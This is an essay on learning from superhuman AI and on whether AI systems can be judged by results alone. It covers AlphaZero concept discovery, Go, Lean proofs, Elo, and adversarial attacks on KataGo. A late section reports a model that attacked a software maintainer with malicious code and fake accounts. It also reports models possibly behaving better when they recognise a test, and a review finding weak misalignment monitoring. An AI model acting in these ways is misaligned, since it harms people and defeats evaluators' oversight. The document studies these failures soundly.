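In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that machines have and people lack. They write this set as M − H, where M is what machines know and H is what humans know. Their example is move 37 from AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol.

Researchers first checked whether AlphaZero's network was likely to contain chess ideas that were new to people. They fed positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network, and counted how many independent directions the resulting lists of numbers covered. In one late layer, the human games covered 7,857 directions and AlphaZero's covered 8,269. The extra directions might represent new ideas, although a direction doesn't have to correspond to anything useful.

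Schut and colleagues represent a concept as one such direction, a list of numbers called a vector. To find candidates, they picked positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since whatever separated them was probably advanced. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it considered worse. They then looked for the simplest vector v that satisfied this condition at each step of the lines:

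v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(worse line)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, and they were (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (2, 3, 4) in the worse one. The vector (0, 1, 0) gives 5 for the first and 3 for the second, so it meets the condition. It also ignores the first number, which is the same in both lines. The real layer has 16,384 numbers, and the method favours vectors that ignore most of them. (If a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality goes the other way.)

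Most vectors found like this are useless for teaching, because they describe something familiar or fit only a single position. Schut and colleagues applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of a concept's positions. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on the others. A concept was worth keeping if the student improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
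- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each remaining vector from the main directions in human games, and then from the main directions in AlphaZero's games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the smaller error, which removed another 27.1 percent.

Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters. For each one that did, Schut and colleagues collected positions in which the same vector favoured AlphaZero's plan, and used them as puzzles with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

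In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed White's bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first put it on g5, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and only then moved it back to e3. The seemingly wasted move was useful because the pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and come out better, a sacrifice that would have lost if the pawn had not advanced.

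### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues gave the puzzles to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. In the first phase, each player tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, the players saw the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

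| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Although they had very little left to learn from other humans, they collectively went from solving 25 percent of the puzzles before to 47 percent afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

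But the grandmasters' results are weak evidence that they learned these particular concepts. Only four players took part, and no control group studied unrelated AlphaZero games before trying the same final puzzles. The grandmasters may have learned only that the answer was usually a strange, quiet move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level already look for such moves. The evidence that their AI student learned specific concepts is stronger because its training was tested against a comparison of this kind.

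The uncertainty is also larger than the paper suggests. It reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but eight gains, three ties and two losses imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as a separate result. The gain could still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

The grandmasters learned from examples, without a verbal explanation. Schut and colleagues chose this method partly because they might have explained the concepts badly. They found the concepts hard to put into words, and describe one as "roughly dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". A player who read only that description would probably learn very little. Teaching by example can therefore work where a verbal explanation fails, but a learner who can't put a concept into words will also find it hard to notice when it doesn't apply.

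### How Go changed after AlphaGo

Go offers evidence from many more players, though not from a controlled experiment. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. They had KataGo choose its own move in each position and estimate the chance of winning after both moves:

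decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo gave its own move a 55 percent chance of winning and the player's move 52 percent, the player scored 97. The scores changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and other strong programs appeared.

Shin and colleagues measured a game's novelty by finding the first move that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in their records. The earlier that move came, the more novel the game. These moves had been coming later as the records grew, but after AlphaGo they began to come earlier.

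The figures support a more modest claim than the paper's title, which suggests that novelty improved people's play. After AlphaGo, ordinary moves improved by 0.60 percentage points and novel ones by 1.11. Novel moves had been 0.61 points worse than ordinary ones before AlphaGo, and were still 0.09 points worse afterwards. Leaving known sequences of moves therefore put players at much less of a disadvantage, which may be why they did it sooner. But only one move per game counts as novel, so most of the total improvement came from other moves.

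Players may also have memorised the programs' openings. Some copying clearly happened, because *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match an AI's. Shin and colleagues made several checks to see whether copying could explain everything:

- They removed the roughly 40 percent of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The rest had still improved.
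- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99 percent of games had reached a sequence that was new to the records, so players could hardly have memorised the answers, but moves 21 to 50 had improved as well.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations, which would have interrupted a memorised sequence. These had improved too.

I find the second check the most convincing, because a player whose move differs from KataGo's first choice may still have copied it from another program. Professionals seem to have learned something they could use in unfamiliar positions.

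### Did they learn from explanations?

The earlier paper *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) uses 1.3 million moves by Korean professional Go players to compare periods when they had different material to learn from. From March 2016, players could see AlphaGo's moves but had to guess the reasons for them. After the open-source program Leela Zero appeared in October 2017, they could enter any position and see the program's candidate moves, its estimated chance of winning after each one, and its prediction of how the game would continue.

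The gap between professional Go players' moves and the AI's narrowed only slightly after AlphaGo's victory, but clearly after Leela Zero's release. Shin and colleagues also used South Korea's compulsory military service as a natural experiment. Players serving without access to the programs did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

They conclude that people learn from an AI's reasoning more than from its actions alone. But Leela Zero also gave players a tireless opponent and as many examples as they wanted, whereas DeepMind had published only a limited number of AlphaGo's games. The conscripts aren't a perfect comparison, because they had less freedom to practise in other ways too.

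Henrik Karlsson, an essayist, doubts that the reasoning mattered much. He got the impression from online discussions among Go players that they mainly use the software to find where their estimated chance of winning suddenly drops, so they can work on their worst mistakes. If so, they were learning from feedback, as a student does from a marked exam. His evidence is informal, but the Korean data don't rule this out.

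The answer matters for designing systems that teach. If Karlsson is right, a Go program could teach well by scoring a player's moves without explaining its own. Even on the other view, the "reasoning" that helped these players was a set of win rates and expected continuations, with no sentence explaining why P10 was better than P7.

*How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) also compared professionals' moves with those of a Go program. According to *Computers and chess masters*, a study of AI's effect on elite chess players, Choi and colleagues found that younger players improved considerably more than older ones, and that the overall gain levelled off in less than two years, at about two percentage points.

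### Passing on a machine's strategy

People can also learn a machine's strategy just by watching it, if the strategy is simple enough. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,155 people played a game of ten moves through a network, gaining or losing points on each link. Players who always took the best immediate reward could score at most 2,000 points. Accepting three small losses early on opened up much larger rewards and allowed scores of up to 2,650. A program learned this second strategy in about five minutes.

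Brinkmann and colleagues arranged the players in 30 groups of five "generations". From the second generation on, each player chose a player from the previous generation, watched that player's moves, copied them and then tried alone. In half the groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines.

In the groups without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the better strategy. In nine of the 15 groups that had started with machines, people were still using it in the last generation, after the machines had gone. The other six groups learned it and then lost it. Each network was new, so players had to learn the general idea. In each later generation, about 30 to 50 percent could describe it in writing. Players had received only demonstrations and scores, with no explanation.

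But the strategy, taking some losses first, is simple enough to state in one sentence. In pilot experiments, people could not learn or pass on strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves. Players could also easily tell from the scores whom to copy, and 87 percent chose the best scorer available. A dispatcher who sees one odd route a day, and never learns how long his own would have taken, has much less information to learn from.

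### Losing skill

Go and chess players study with engines but have to compete without them, so they have a strong reason to practise. Most people who use AI at work never have to manage without it, and they may lose skills.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to spot growths in the bowel. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without the AI. The study was observational, so differences between the patients might explain part of the drop, but the result is worrying because doctors still need this skill when the AI is unavailable.

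A system that gives answers can also stop people from learning a skill. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish school students different kinds of help with maths practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher in practice than those without one, but 17 percent lower in a later exam that everyone took without AI. A second chatbot, which gave hints written with teachers' help instead of answers, raised practice scores by 127 percent and largely avoided the harm, but its users did no better in the exam than students who had practised without a chatbot.

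Neither of these systems was superhuman, but a superhuman one would give people even less reason to practise. How much this matters depends on the user's job. A dispatcher who can no longer plan 200 deliveries by hand has lost little if another planning system can take over when the first one fails. The loss is more serious if his employer expects him to notice bad plans. The system could help him keep in practice by having him plan a few deliveries before it shows its own plan, then showing him how the two compare. Go players use their engines in roughly this way.

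### What depends on search

A learner could absorb everything in AlphaGo Zero's network and still lack most of what makes the system superhuman. Silver and colleagues measured an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the network picked moves without looking ahead. The version that beat Lee Sedol was rated 3,739, and *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has had a rating above 3,900. So the network's immediate judgement, the part most like a player's intuition, was not superhuman by itself. A person with that intuition would also calculate ahead, but couldn't run 1,600 simulations before every move.

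The Korean data fit this. The professionals improved in roughly their own first 50 moves of a game. Their later moves stayed about as far behind the AI's as before, probably because positions in the middle of a game are complicated and rarely resemble one another. In the bishop puzzle, likewise, a grandmaster can learn to consider provoking a pawn before settling the bishop, but he still has to calculate whether the queen sacrifice works in that position.

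Ten years of studying with Go engines have not brought the best human players level with them. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one. But 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* reports that in the deciding game he had a two-stone head start and five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. He began that game about 18.5 points ahead and won by 11.5, so KataGo gained about 7 points on him. 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credits his win to avoiding fights and playing for territory, which kept him out of the positions where calculation matters most.

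A route planner's knowledge probably divides in a similar way. After a year of comparing its plans with his own, a dispatcher might learn to leave one district until after the school run, or to accept a long first leg because it shortens the rest of the day. He could use these rules with any planner or teach them to a new colleague. But he couldn't use them to work out the best order for tomorrow's 200 deliveries, which the planner finds by comparing far more routes than he could read.

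## Can a system be judged by its results alone?

A dispatcher can time a drive without understanding how the planner found the route. Outcome-based evaluation judges a system by its measured results rather than its reasons. Doctors already judge most medicines this way. In Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), Stanford medical professor Nigam Shah points out that nobody fully knows how most of the 4,900 drugs in routine use work. Doctors prescribe them because randomised trials showed that they help, and Shah thinks careful testing should often be enough for AI models too.

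A computer can sometimes prove that a particular answer is right, but a system's good record shows only that its earlier answers mostly turned out well. The next one may concern a situation that the record doesn't include.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Finding two whole numbers that multiply to 9,991 takes a while by hand. The pair 97 and 103 is a simple certificate, because someone given the two numbers can check them in a few seconds without knowing where they came from.

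Mathematicians can now get certificates for whole proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are so many steps. In Lean, the most popular program for this among mathematicians, the author writes both the theorem and its proof in a precise language. Lean rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from a rule of logic, a definition or an earlier theorem. Its library has nearly 300,000 theorems that a new proof can cite.

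Writing formal proofs used to be slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic's AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean. By November they could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Nobody has to read all 13 million lines, because the Lean software checks the proof.

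AI systems also find new proofs and have Lean check them. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October 2026, announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models found the proof on 18 October and put it into Lean the next day. The announcement also included a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many computer scientists had used to argue that certain problems are hard.

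The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions that each mention three of them, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of values meets every condition. With 30 variables there are already more than a billion choices to try. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the hypothesis as the claim that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Apart from a much smaller factor, OpenAI's method needs only

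2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

The exponent grows more slowly than n, so it drops below cn for large enough puzzles, whatever c is. Fortnow hadn't checked the proof, but two days after the announcement he thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast". The Navier–Stokes proof was also checked in Lean, which Scientific American reported "all but guarantees its correctness".

The guarantee covers the statement Lean checked, which may be narrower than what people want to know. For example, OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than its paper. The theorem also doesn't make the method useful. The exponent is about 0.74n for a thousand variables and still 0.63n for a trillion, using natural logarithms and ignoring the constant in the big-O notation. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the method will ever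 beat the programs people already use for such puzzles. The method also gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, the textbook version of route planning.

Lean also can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, if 3 and 5 are entered as natural numbers, Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0, so a formula that looks right can make a different claim. On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with complete Lean proofs at 42 percent, while Quanta Magazine puts it at about a third. The paper noted four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 372 proofs and repaired 14.

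To catch a mistranslated statement, someone who knows the subject has to read it and the definitions it relies on, which are usually much shorter than the proof. An account of how the AI found its proof wouldn't reveal the mistake. Lean can't catch it either, but it still checks proofs more strictly than human readers do. The startup Axiom Math used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over tens of thousands of pages that no person had fully understood. It found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

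### Mathematicians still wanted to understand

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies treating famous problems as benchmarks. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of understanding because people could do it only by finding new ideas, which others then simplified and taught. An AI system can now supply the solution without anyone simplifying or teaching the ideas behind it.

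After AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, De Toffoli and Duede argued in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people insight, so the AI's result wasn't one. Their objection is about what mathematicians should value, and it gives no reason to doubt that the hypothesis is true. Someone who only needs to know whether it's true can still use the result.

People can also check a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours on a difficult manuscript as a graduate student in 1985, until he felt he had checked every step. His advisor stopped him and asked instead for the intuition behind the proof, and Fortnow writes that he "had nothing."

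The AI's own account of its reasoning doesn't necessarily help people understand a result. Henry Yuen had proved a weaker version of one of the theorems in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumes that OpenAI's proof is correct, partly because of the Lean version, but expects to need time to digest it. He found the document describing the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque".

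People did much of the work of making the 3-SAT result understandable, and they did it quickly. Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof that gave up some of the method's speed for clarity. Fortnow recommends that readers start with O'Donnell's. A month later, according to Cook (2026), Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof, *An elementary refutation of ETH*. They credit ChatGPT with a lot of help but say the main ideas are their own.

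Anthropic had posted its own refutation. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a Claude model found the core method on 16 October without human input. The paper's web page is labelled "Human understanding: some parts". This is a clear example of a result that people can trust before they understand it. The certificate probably also sped up the simpler proofs, because people are reluctant to spend a week clarifying an argument that may be wrong.

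### How far a plan is from the best one

A route planner can rarely prove quickly that its plan is the best possible, but it can often prove that the plan is close. Suppose a schedule costs £1,030, and the program has also proved that no valid schedule costs less than £1,000. The best schedule then costs somewhere between the two, so this one is at most 3 percent above it:

(1,030 − 1,000) / 1,000 = 0.03

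The schedule may even be the best one. The manager doesn't need to know how the program found it, or whether it came from a person or a coin toss.

Programs usually get such a lower bound by dropping some of the rules. Removing a rule can't make the best plan worse, so no plan for the real problem can beat the best plan for the easier one. Suppose a firm has to deliver 70 crates in vans that hold 20 each. Considering only total space, it needs at least 3.5 vans, which means four. If the planner finds a plan that uses four vans, no other plan can use fewer.

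A bound can also be much too low. If the firm has to deliver 30 machines that each take up 11 of a van's 20 spaces, the same calculation gives a bound of 17 vans. But two machines don't fit in one van, so the firm needs 30. A plan with 30 vans is therefore the best possible, even though it uses 76 percent more vans than the bound. So a large gap may only mean that the bound is too low, though a small gap is still strong evidence that a plan is good.

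This is the most useful check for the dispatcher with 200 deliveries, who can already tell whether a plan is valid. If the gap is 1 percent, he knows that no other plan would cut the cost by more than about 1 percent, so he can stop looking for a better one. Some solvers also log the steps behind the bound so that a smaller, simpler program can check them, which protects him against bugs in the solver.

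The bound doesn't protect him against errors in the planner's data. If the bridge is closed but the data lists it as open, both the plan and the bound are calculated for the wrong road network. An explanation that lists the roads and travel times behind the route could reveal the error, as could a driver's phone call, but an explanation of how the solver searched could not.

### Ratings from contests

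Go and chess programs play against opponents, so people can judge them by who wins. The usual summary is an Elo rating, which turns results into a single number for each player. The formula for player A's expected score against player B is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. If A's rating is 400 points higher, the expected score is 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. After each game, the ratings change in proportion to the surprise:

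new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

With K set to 20, A gains about 2 points for beating B and loses about 18 if B wins. The ratings settle down after enough games, and calculating them doesn't require anyone to explain a move.

The formula also predicts results that nobody has tested. The final version of AlphaGo Zero is rated 1,446 points above the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee, which means it would lose about one game in 4,100. This prediction is extrapolated from far fewer games, most of them against other opponents.

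Elo also assumes that strength is a single quantity, so a player who beats strong opponents should beat weak ones even more often. That isn't true of rock, paper, scissors, and it turned out not to be true of Go.

### A superhuman program that loses to bad play

Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo to learn that copy's weaknesses, and it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It wins by tricking KataGo into blunders, not by playing strong Go. Elo's formula would still put it about 600 points above KataGo and far above every human, because the formula uses only the results of games.

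The adversary lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The adversary could still win when KataGo searched further, even at ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, who plays Go well, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers then added positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports what happened when researchers trained new attackers against the improved versions:

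| KataGo version | Positions searched per move | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) also tested repeated rounds of attack and defence and a different kind of neural network, and newly trained attackers beat those defences too. The attackers' falling win rates suggest that the attack was getting harder. But a program that loses more than half its games to an opponent built to exploit it still has a serious weakness, and nobody had fixed it as of those 2024 tests.

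Years of ordinary matches didn't reveal this weakness, because good players don't normally play in a way that creates such rings. KataGo's results against them were accurate, but irrelevant to anyone facing an opponent who is looking for a weakness. A bank's fraud detector faces such opponents every day, while a route planner mostly doesn't.

An explanation might have revealed the fault during a game. KataGo can display which points it expects each player to own, and people find these positions easy to judge, so a decent player could have seen that KataGo was counting a doomed group as alive. This is almost the reverse of move 37, where people doubted a good move. But the display could have revealed the fault only once someone had produced such a position. Wang and colleagues studied KataGo's internal activity on ring-shaped groups, but by then they knew from the attack where to look.

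### Trials and records

Most systems can't be tested against an opponent or by checking a proof, so the best evidence is usually a randomised trial. A delivery company could toss a coin each morning to decide whether the planning software or the dispatcher plans the day. If the dispatcher chose, he might give the software the quiet days and make it look better than it is. With a coin toss, differences in traffic and weather tend to even out. Random assignment also addresses the complaint of Amazon's planners that overrides make software impossible to measure.

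Suppose each side plans 100 days, and the average driving time is 412 minutes with the planner and 430 with the dispatcher. If times vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 40 minutes, the standard error of the difference is

40 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 5.7 minutes

The planner therefore saves between about 7 and 29 minutes a day, with 95 percent confidence. This is good evidence that the company should use it, even though no one has examined the reasons for any of the routes.

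A record without randomisation is weaker evidence, because the system and the humans may have handled different cases. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compared its cars with human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Waymo's cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That figure depends on choosing human drivers who cover similar roads, and Waymo made the comparison itself. But the gap is so large that only a big mistake in the comparison would eliminate it.

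Short track records deserve more suspicion. Shah imagines a model that predicts which hospital patients will die within 24 hours, and argues that a doctor only needs to know that it was right nine of the last ten times. But nine out of ten is consistent with a true success rate from about 56 to nearly 100 percent. A doctor deciding whether to call the family would want a longer record.

### Failures too rare to have happened yet

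A spotless record shows less than people tend to think. Suppose a system fails with probability p each time, independently. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

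p ≈ 3 / n

After n clean trials, one can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Clean trials | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

AlphaGo Zero beat the earlier AlphaGo 100–0, but at 95 percent confidence that result is still consistent with a loss rate of nearly 3 percent. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, a planner would have to make about 30,000 plans without a failure, which would take 82 years at one plan a day. If one plan failed, it would need about 47,000.

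The worst outcomes can be too rare to judge a system by, as driving shows. Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier than American drivers, who then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo's analysis covers about that distance, 270 million miles. That is enough to show a clear difference in injuries, which are more common, but not to settle much about deaths.

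The trials also have to resemble the situations in which people will use the system. A million simulated trips past the same five roadworks should count as closer to five trials than to a million, because they repeat the same few situations.

Waymo's record also illustrates this problem. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's cars from freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of them had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 and that a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. The department called the incursions an imminent hazard. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other cities too, its second such halt of the year. Waymo says no collisions or injuries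 resulted.

The ban could be justified even if the 82 percent figure is accurate. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes, one of them in a construction zone. A fleet with ten crashes in construction zones and eight everywhere else would have 82 percent fewer crashes overall, but ten times as many in construction zones. Waymo's real figures for construction zones may look nothing like this, but no one could tell from the overall average.

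Waymo's developers may not have foreseen the problem of closed lanes in the spring, but they knew about it by November, because similar incidents on 18 May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps. An explanation as the car drove past the cones would not have helped a passenger and might have caused panic. But the engineers needed to know why the cars entered the closures in May, and the repeat suggests that they either misdiagnosed the cause or didn't fully fix it.

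### Measuring the wrong thing

A large, random and fair test can still measure the wrong result. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such beats predict sudden death. Echt and colleagues (1991) reported a randomised trial that counted deaths instead of irregular beats. Among patients on two of these drugs, 63 of 755 died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

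This case is awkward for both sides of the argument about explanations. The drugs had good results by the measure doctors were using, and there was a sensible explanation for them. A better measure revealed the fault, while more explanation of the same kind would only have made doctors more confident in the drugs.

In another medical case, the explanation did reveal the fault. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a project that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but one of the readable models had learned a rule that asthma lowered the risk. This was true in the records because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent these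 patients home instead.

Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals wouldn't have revealed the problem, because those records contain the same pattern. A randomised trial probably would have, but some patients would have died as a result. The developers could see the problem in the readable model and worried that the network had learned it too, so they didn't use the network. When a system is tested on past records, it helps a lot if someone who knows the subject can inspect what the system learned before anyone acts on it.

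Ordinary users are less likely to make such a discovery. Stanford HAI describes experiments at Microsoft Research in which people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. When an apartment was unusual, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, the model's estimate was bad. Seeing the estimate alone made people rightly suspicious, so they followed it less than people who could also see the model's calculation.

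A developer may also have reasons to choose a flattering explanation. Raidl, Bordt and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, point out that a complex system's decision usually has many plausible explanations, and that the developer picks the method that produces them. When a bank and its applicant want different things, the researchers would rather have people test the system. They add that society first has to agree on what it expects from the system, which is also the difficult part of choosing a measure. A system trained on a badly chosen score may also learn to score well without meeting those expectations.

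Some effects appear only after the test has ended. A three-week trial of a route planner will measure fuel and driving time, but not how many drivers resign in the following year because the routes leave them no time for lunch. The doctors in Poland who found fewer growths without their AI had not become worse on the first day they used it. Counting solved problems also won't show for years whether students still develop the skill they used to get from working on such problems, which is what the Fields medallists worry about.

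An explanation of one output is nearly useless for finding these faults, because that output may be good. A list of what the planner is designed to minimise is more helpful. If a manager sees fuel, distance and overtime on the list but not breaks, she can guess that staff will miss breaks before any of them resign over it. She still has to keep measuring the planner's results after that.

### Systems that recognise a test

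Judging a system by its results assumes that it behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently when tested, because the company's engineers had written software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only while it was running. Researchers found the excess emissions by measuring them on ordinary roads.

Nobody has to program this into a language model deliberately. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) examines a July 2026 test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that its target was a real, unrelated person. Asked separately, the model often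 said that such an attack would be harmful.

Anyone who had relied on the model's stated views would therefore have expected better behaviour, which is a strong argument for looking at results. But the institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved, or they may behave better when they think someone is watching. The attack rate alone can't distinguish these possibilities. Nor can the 3/n rule, since 30,000 clean trials of a system that recognises tests show only how it behaves in tests.

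Here the models' explanations were useful, because their remarks about being tested revealed that the lower attack rate is hard to interpret. But testers can't conclude from a model's silence that it hasn't noticed the test, since models often leave out the hints that changed their answers. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, or they can measure behaviour in ordinary use, as the emissions researchers did, though for dangerous behaviour that means letting some of it happen.

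METR faced a similar difficulty when it examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, the pursuit of goals their developers didn't intend. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's best guess was that the claim was right. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

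METR's reviewers needed to know how Anthropic tested and monitored its models and what those methods would have missed, so a model's explanation of any single answer wouldn't have settled their doubts. They agreed mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of the safeguards or the training. That reason gets weaker as models become more capable, even if the test results stay the same.

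## Is an explanation owed even when the results are good?

Suppose a company has tested a planning system as thoroughly as it can and found that it plans better than people do. Some philosophers think the company then needs no explanations from the system. Others think the company still owes explanations to the people the system's decisions affect, however good the results are.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

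Like Nigam Shah, the philosopher Alex John London points to treatments that doctors have used without knowing why they work, such as lithium and, for nearly a century, aspirin. He argued in 2019 that doctors shouldn't choose a less accurate AI system just because they can understand it. According to Buijsman's *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026), London thinks this choice harms patients because doctors will miss more diseases and order more unnecessary tests.

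London also thinks explanations have done damage in medicine. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with very extensive operations, on the theory that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will stand because she knows nearly all the causes that matter. Medical knowledge has far more gaps, so in medicine a good trial is usually better evidence than a good theory.

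This argument is weaker for planning software, because people choose the software's goals. Scientists don't fully know why lithium works, but if a company's staff rota is meant to keep overtime low, somebody at the company decided that. If the company can't tell an employee about that decision, the reason isn't a lack of scientific knowledge.

London would let hospitals use a model only for the exact task on which someone has tested it, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. That rule would have stopped hospitals from using the pneumonia model, with its mistake about asthma, to decide who could go home, but only if someone had noticed that this was a different task from predicting deaths under the usual care.

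### What people want explanations for

Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that people who ask for interpretable systems usually want something else, such as a justification for relying on the output or protection from discrimination. She argues that an explanation is one way to get these things, and that people who treat it as the goal tend to overlook other ways. She also thinks that "interpretable" has no precise meaning for algorithms. Pedeferri (2021) summarizes the paper and quotes her comparison with a person who, when asked for their reasons, describes how their neurons are firing.

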